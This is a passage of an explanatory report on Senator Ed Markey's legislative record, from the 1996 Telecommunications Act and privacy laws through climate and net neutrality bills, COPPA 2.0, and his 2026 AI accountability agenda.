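The most serious complaint about the 1996 Act is that it let a few companies buy up much of American broadcasting. It abolished the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own and loosened the local limits. In television, it removed a 12-station limit and let one owner's stations reach 35% of the national audience, up from 25%. Radio changed fastest, with Clear Channel growing from about 40 stations before the law to around 1,200 within a few years.

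Markey had tried to limit this. In August 1995 he offered an amendment to keep limits on owning both a cable system and a television station in the same market, and to cap the national audience of any one owner. An opponent replied, according to the Congressional Record, that the marketplace would protect local programming without government help. The House adopted the amendment, and the final law contained a 35% cap. Markey helped preserve a limit on national television ownership, but he also supported the final bill, which loosened limits on radio ownership.

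The law's defenders argue that broadcasters needed to grow to compete for advertising with cable and, later, the internet. The 2026 Republican memorandum notes that Americans now watch more streaming than either broadcast or cable television, and that streaming companies don't face the same ownership rules. This is a good reason to revisit limits written in 1996, but a weaker defense of the original decision, because streaming barely existed then.

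The dispute continues. In March 2026 the FCC waived the cap, now 39%, so that Nexstar could buy stations from Tegna and reach 54.5% of the national audience. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called the waiver illegal in the committee Democrats' *Pallone on Anniversary of Telecommunications Act* (2026). The Republican memorandum says only that the FCC's authority is disputed.

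### The fight over credit

When Markey ran for the Senate in 2013, the Republican campaign committee mocked him for supposedly claiming to have "invented the satellite dish, low-cost mobile phone calls," and more. It compared him to Al Gore, whose opponents had ridiculed him for claiming to have invented the internet. The committee probably didn't know that Gore had offered the Senate version of Tauzin's amendment in 1992, which made the comparison more apt.

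Yglesias (2013), in *Ed Markey Passed Some Good Laws In The 1990s*, showed that Markey had not claimed any such inventions, only a leading role in laws that helped these businesses grow. The record of H.R. 3636 supports this. But Yglesias went too far in calling the rule on selling channels to satellite companies "Markey's provision." Tauzin added it to the bill, though Markey argued for it and ran the subcommittee that prepared the bill.

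### Knowledge, notice and no

Markey's privacy work grew out of his work on communications, since communications companies learn a lot about their customers. The 1984 cable law already required cable operators to tell subscribers how they used personal data and generally barred them from disclosing it. Satellite companies, which Markey had just helped enter the market, had no such duties.

In June 1996 he introduced a bill to apply the same privacy protections to every technology. His statement in *Communications Privacy and Consumer Empowerment Act* (Markey, 1996) set out three rights, which he called "Knowledge, Notice, and No." People should know when someone is collecting information about them, receive conspicuous notice if the collector intends to reuse or sell it, and be able to refuse. He gave the example of cookies, small files that let websites recognize a browser and track its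 user's visits, often without the user's knowledge.

The bill would have had federal agencies look first for technical tools and voluntary industry standards that protected these rights. The government would have had to step in where the tools didn't exist or an industry refused to adopt the standards. The approach was cautious. The third right was also weaker than it sounds, because a right to say no usually lets a company use the data until the customer objects, and many people never read the notice.

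### Children's data and the title of "House author"

Congress chose a stricter rule for children in COPPA, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13. Markey's Senate office calls him the law's "House author," a title that depends on events in the second half of 1998.

Senator Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat, introduced the Senate's children's privacy bill, S. 2326, in July 1998. Markey introduced H.R. 4667, the Electronic Privacy Bill of Rights Act, on October 1. ProPublica's *H.R.4667* (1998) shows that the House sent it to a subcommittee and took no further action. Congress passed COPPA later that month as part of a huge spending bill, which Clinton signed on October 21.

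The children's section of Markey's bill closely resembled the enacted law, COPPA. Both barred operators of sites directed at children from collecting personal information from children under 13 in violation of federal rules. COPPA also covered operators of general sites who actually knew that a user was a child. It left out the second part of Markey's bill, on examining privacy protections for adults.

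Markey sponsored a House counterpart to the Senate bill that became the basis of COPPA. Calling him the "House author" is accurate in that sense, but it can mislead readers into thinking that his bill became the law or that it came first. He has a better claim to credit for arguing in 1996 that "children's privacy is a subset of a parent's privacy rights," which is close to the principle behind parental consent. He has since tried to extend COPPA to teenagers.

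### The catalog and the banks

In 1999 Congress was preparing to let banks, securities firms and insurers combine, which would bring together customer records that separate companies had held. When the House Commerce Committee took up the bill on June 10, Markey offered an amendment to give customers more control over those records.

Markey found an unexpected ally in Joe Barton, a conservative Texas Republican. According to Hoofnagle and Honig's *Victoria's Secret and Financial Privacy*, Barton had begun receiving Victoria's Secret catalogs at his Washington home, though neither he nor his wife had bought anything from the company there. He didn't want his wife to think he was buying lingerie for women in Washington. He suspected his credit union of giving out the address, since almost no other business had it. Hoofnagle and Honig think the credit union more likely passed it to a credit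 reporting agency, which sold it. Barton's support helped get the amendment through the committee despite strong opposition from the banks.

The amendment would have let customers stop a bank from sharing their information with outside firms and with its own affiliates, according to the ACLU's *With House Engaged in Privacy Battle, Congress Must Protect Medical, Financial Information* (1999). It never reached the House floor because on June 30 the Rules Committee, which decides what amendments members may offer to major bills, refused to allow a vote on it.

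The House instead voted 427 to 1 for a milder privacy amendment by three Republicans, Marge Roukema of New Jersey and Michael Oxley and Deborah Pryce of Ohio. Roukema claimed credit for the enacted privacy rules in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on S. 900, Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (1999), and her claim is stronger than Markey's. Hoofnagle and Honig write that Markey's amendment added the privacy title to the act, but the version that passed was not his. But his victory in committee may well have pushed Republican leaders to offer something, since they could no longer treat privacy as only a liberal concern.

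The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which the House approved by 362 to 57 in November, requires financial companies to tell customers their privacy policies and restricts the sharing of account numbers with telemarketers. Customers can stop a company from giving their information to unaffiliated firms, with some exceptions. But Voteview's *Key Vote 106th Congress > House > Vote 568* (1999) confirms that this right doesn't cover a bank's affiliates. A bank that merged with an insurer could therefore share customer records with it even if the customer objected, which Markey had wanted to prevent. Roukema herself agreed that the privacy rules didn't go far enough. But an amendment by Senator Paul Sarbanes of Maryland left states free to pass stricter ones.

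## Bills that have not become law: climate, net neutrality, children's data and AI

Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills in each two-year term and enact only a few percent of them, so a bill's failure doesn't necessarily reflect badly on its sponsor. A failed bill is usually good evidence of what its sponsor wanted and, if it passed one chamber, that he could find votes for it. How well it would have worked is mostly guesswork.

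The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a project of political scientists at the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University, scores members of Congress on their bills. It follows each bill through five stages, from introduction to enactment, and gives major bills more weight than ceremonial ones. The average member of each chamber scores 1. Members of the majority tend to score much higher because their party decides which bills get a vote, so the center also compares members with others of similar standing. The standard score is a poor guide to Markey's career because it credits only a bill's sponsor, and the best-known bill with his name on it had a different sponsor.

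### A cap on emissions

Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, sponsored the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009 while he chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Markey, who chaired the committee's energy and environment subcommittee, was the only cosponsor, which is why most people call the bill Waxman-Markey.

The bill would have put a yearly cap on greenhouse gases from power plants, fuel suppliers and large factories, the source of about 85% of American emissions. The government would have issued one permit for each ton under the cap, and companies would have had to turn in a permit for every ton they were responsible for. A company that could cut emissions cheaply could have sold its spare permits to one that couldn't. The cap would have shrunk over time to meet targets of 17% below the 2005 level for these sources by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050.

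In 2008 Markey had introduced his own climate bill, which would have auctioned nearly all the permits. Waxman-Markey would have given away about four-fifths of them at first, many to local electric companies, which would have had to use their value to protect customers from higher bills. Companies could also have paid for "offsets," such as forest planting, instead of cutting their own emissions. These concessions won over Democrats from coal and manufacturing districts, but Greenpeace and some other environmental groups opposed the bill as too weak.

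Republicans called the bill an energy tax that would drive factories abroad. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that its net cost in 2020 would average about $175 per household, not counting any benefit from slowing climate change. The House passed the bill 219 to 212 on June 26, 2009, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against.

The Senate never voted on the Waxman-Markey climate bill. John Kerry worked on several alternatives, the last with Joseph Lieberman and the Republican Lindsey Graham, who withdrew in April 2010. In July the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing a climate bill because he didn't have the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

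People still disagree about why the bill failed. Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, argued in 2013 that environmental groups had bargained with corporations in Washington and built too little support elsewhere, while conservative activists were turning Republican voters against climate laws. Others blame President Obama for putting health care first and for offering more offshore drilling without getting votes in return. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that corporate lobbying had lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points.

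All of this may have mattered, but the votes were hard to find from the start. Democrats held 60 Senate seats for only a few months, several of those seats were in coal or industrial states, and unemployment was near 10%. Better tactics might have won a few more senators, though probably not enough. American emissions fell more than 17% by 2020 anyway, because of cheap natural gas, renewable power and the pandemic. The later targets would have been much harder to meet without a law.

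In February 2019 Markey and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Green New Deal, a non-binding resolution that called for a ten-year national effort to reach net-zero emissions and guarantee well-paid jobs. Republicans forced a Senate vote on a copy of it that March. It failed 0 to 57, and Markey and most other Democrats voted "present" in protest.

### Net neutrality

In May 2006, Markey introduced his first bill on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block, slow or charge extra for particular lawful traffic. A month later he offered the rule as an amendment to a larger telecommunications bill, but it failed by 269 to 152. He introduced two more bills, in 2008 and 2009, and neither got a floor vote.

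The FCC then tried to set net neutrality rules without Congress. The 1996 Act made this difficult. It lets the agency regulate a "telecommunications service" much like a telephone company but gives it little power over an "information service," and Congress had not made clear which one broadband was. The FCC adopted rules in 2010, and a court struck down most of them in 2014. The agency moved broadband into the more regulated category in 2015, then moved it back and repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, after Republicans took control of the agency.

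Markey led the Senate effort to undo that repeal. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent agency decision by simple majority, and 30 senators can force a vote over the majority leader's objection. On May 16, 2018, the Senate passed Markey's resolution 52 to 47, with three Republicans in favor. It was an unusual win for a member of the minority, but House leaders never held a vote, and the resolution expired at the end of that year's session.

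Opponents said that telephone-style regulation discouraged investment and that providers had little reason to block popular sites. The widespread blocking that some supporters predicted did not follow the repeal, which supports the opponents' argument. But providers also had other reasons not to block sites, because California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018 and they knew that a future FCC might restore the federal rules.

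The FCC restored net neutrality rules in April 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that broadband is an information service under the law. As of 2026, the United States has no federal net neutrality rules, though some states have their own. A future FCC would find it very hard to restore federal rules without Congress, so the statute Markey proposed in 2006 is now the most realistic way to get a lasting national rule.

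### Teenagers and COPPA 2.0

In 2011 Markey and Joe Barton, his Republican ally in the fight over bank records, introduced the Do Not Track Kids Act to extend children's privacy protections to teenagers. It became the model for COPPA 2.0, which Markey now sponsors with Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican. *Markey outlines where US Senate stands with children's online safety*, by the privacy association IAPP, reports that there has been a new version of the bill in each of the last six Congresses.

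COPPA stops protecting children when they turn 13. According to the text in the Congressional Record, the Senate version of COPPA 2.0 would cover teenagers up to their 17th birthday. Teenagers could consent to data collection themselves, while parents would still decide for younger children. The bill would ban companies from using personal data to target ads at a particular child or teenager, but allow ads that match the content of a page. Families could have a young person's data deleted. Companies could no longer defend themselves by saying that nobody had told them a user's age if the circumstances made it obvious.

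In 2024, the Senate passed COPPA 2.0 and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) as a package by 91 to 3, but the package stalled in the House. On March 5, 2026, the Senate passed COPPA 2.0 alone by unanimous consent, meaning no senator objected. In his speech that day, Markey said of COPPA, "I passed the original," an even bigger claim than his office's description of him as its "House author."

Meanwhile, the House had started on its own version of COPPA 2.0. In a December 2025 statement on its introduction, Senator Markey said it would "strip states of essential tools" to protect young people. The dispute was over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, supported the substance of COPPA 2.0 in a letter to the House committee but asked for a single national standard. The request is reasonable because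 a website reaches every state at once and a small company can't easily follow dozens of different rules. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, gave the best answer in Broadband Breakfast's *House Panel Advances 18-Bill Kids’ Online Safety Package*, saying that only state laws were keeping up with new products and that a federal ceiling would stop them.

In June 2026 the leaders of the House committee reached a compromise that gave the states most of what Markey wanted for them. They put COPPA 2.0 into a larger bill, the KIDS Act, which the House passed on June 29 by 267 to 117. *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, explains that the bill would override only state laws that conflict with it and would leave stricter ones in force. The House text is now stronger than Markey's in the ages it covers. It protects teenagers through age 17 and treats 13-year-olds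 as children, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The main obstacle to COPPA 2.0, which Markey has worked on for 15 years, is now a dispute between the House and Senate over KOSA. The Senate version of KOSA would give platforms a legal "duty of care" to prevent certain harms to minors, and the House left that duty out. Richard Blumenthal, one of KOSA's lead sponsors, called the House bill "dead in the Senate," according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). Markey does not fully support KOSA himself. When it cleared a Senate committee in August, he repeated his concern that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people (Senator Markey's office, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026). Both versions of COPPA 2.0 will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless the two chambers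 agree on one.

Another objection applies to both versions. Joe Mullin of EFF warned in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) that if companies are liable for users they should have known were minors, they will start checking everyone's age with identity documents or face scans. Those checks could increase the data collection that the bill is meant to reduce.

### What a letter can do

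Markey also gets information from companies by writing to them, which requires no vote. In May 2012 he asked nine wireless carriers how often police and other agencies demanded customer records. Together they reported at least 1.3 million requests in 2011 for text messages, callers' locations and other data. A single request could cover many people. No comparable national count had been public before.

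Markey drafted a bill to limit the practice, but it did not pass. In early 2014, Verizon and AT&T began publishing regular counts of government requests. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about government surveillance probably put more pressure on them than Markey did, though his letters had already shown that the companies could produce the numbers.

### The AI accountability agenda

In July 2023, three months after the bill on autonomous nuclear launch, Markey and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced two modest bills on AI and biological threats, neither of which became law. One would have required the Department of Health and Human Services to assess whether AI could help people develop dangerous pathogens, and the other would have required it to prepare a strategy for responding to such threats.

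Neither subject appears in the AI accountability agenda that Markey announced on July 10, 2026. Senator Markey's office (2026) described the agenda as a response to "the immediate harms of AI." The full document, *AI Accountability Agenda*, groups bills, some of them several years old, under six headings.

| Bill | Main requirement | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Civil Rights Act | Independent audits for bias; human appeals | Introduced in both chambers |
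| Youth AI Privacy Act | No ads to minors in chatbots; no manipulative design; limits on memory | Introduced |
| COPPA 2.0 | Privacy rules for teenagers | Passed the Senate in March |
| No Robot Bosses Act | Employers may not rely mainly on software to hire, fire or promote | Introduced |
| Right to Override Act | Health workers may overrule AI without punishment | Introduced |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Data centers must report energy use and pollution | Introduced |
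| Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts Act | Federal certificate before construction | Discussion draft in July |
| Equal Tax Act | Investment income taxed like wages for people making over $1 million | Introduced |

Other members of Congress have also failed to get AI bills enacted. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list updated in August, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images posted without consent.

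The AI Civil Rights Act, which Markey first introduced in 2024 and reintroduced in December 2025, covers software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Developers and the organizations using the software would have to test it for discrimination before deploying it, and an independent auditor would have to check the results. The bill would ban discriminatory algorithms and let people appeal a decision to a human. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private citizens could all enforce it.

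Markey's office gives the example of a Massachusetts woman whose rental application failed in 2021 because of a low score from an algorithm. Her references showed 16 years of on-time rent, but she was told nobody could override the score. She sued for discrimination and later settled. Under the bill, she could have taken her references to a person, and the company would have had to check for bias before it scored her.

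Auditors would need a definition of bias, but the common ones conflict. If two groups repay loans at different rates, a lender's scores generally can't both predict repayment equally well for each group and make mistakes at the same rate for each. Computer scientists proved this about ten years ago, and no audit can avoid the conflict. The bill would also apply to software that never uses race or sex but still produces worse results for one group, a standard that many businesses and the Trump administration reject. Still, American law already forbids discrimination in lending, housing and employment, and testing software before it is used would spare some people from having to discover discrimination and sue.

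The bills on work and health care also depend on a human making the final decision, which can be a weak protection. A manager who approves every dismissal the software recommends might satisfy the No Robot Bosses Act without exercising any judgment. The Right to Override Act has a better safeguard because it protects the person who disagrees with the software. Markey's office describes a California nurse who knew that a sepsis alert was wrong but drew the patient's blood anyway, for fear of punishment. Nurses also sometimes overrule alerts that are right, so hospitals would have to watch for both kinds of error.

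The data center bill is the most ambitious. In *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*, Stan (2026) reported that a company would need FCC certification before starting construction, and that the agency would have to find that the site "will not harm the public interest." According to a summary from Senator Markey's office (2026), the July draft would also make data centers pay for the grid connections they need, fund clean energy and storage to match their demand, and use less power when the grid is under stress. State and local permits would still be required.

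The public-interest test comes from broadcasting, where the FCC has long used a similar one to license stations. The agency knows much less about groundwater and power lines. Such a vague standard would also invite lawsuits and delay. The best argument for federal action is that the costs spread far beyond the town that approves a data center. Markey's office cites an estimate that data centers added $9.3 billion in 2025 to the bills of customers on the PJM grid, which serves all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. But making the companies pay for the grid would address that problem directly, with or without an FCC certificate.

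### The states and the next Congress

Markey opposes federal override of state AI laws for the same reason he opposed federal override in COPPA 2.0. In his agenda he argues that "Congress shouldn’t stop states from regulating AI" and says he assembled a coalition to defeat such attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment, led by Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, that removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump nevertheless issued an executive order against state AI laws that December. By June 2026 the White House was offering to support online safety laws for children if Congress would override state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* (Stan, 2026).

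The case for one national rule is stronger for the safety testing of advanced AI models than for most of what Markey wants to regulate, because a developer can't sensibly build a different model for each state. The FRONTIER Act, introduced by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would make testing and auditing requirements uniform. The journalist Rebecca Kern explained in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that states could still regulate harms involving children, employment and discrimination. States could therefore still act on much of Markey's agenda.

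On December 1, 2026, Markey made his case at the National Press Club in Washington by comparing AI with broadband. He said Congress faced the same question in 1996: "Will this revolution benefit everyone or just the companies that stand to profit?" Saxena (2026) reported in *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act, Sen. Markey Now Has a 6-Part Agenda* that Markey also called the midterm elections a referendum on AI and data centers.

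The comparison works best for E-Rate, since many schools and libraries might otherwise have waited years for the internet. It works less well for the rest of the 1996 Act because that law relied mainly on competition to protect customers. Markey's AI bills rely on bans, audits and permits, and are more like COPPA and the Cable Act of 1992.

Democrats will control Congress from January (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*, 2026), so Markey will be in the majority again. He will have to reintroduce every bill that hasn't passed by then, and Trump can still veto any that pass.
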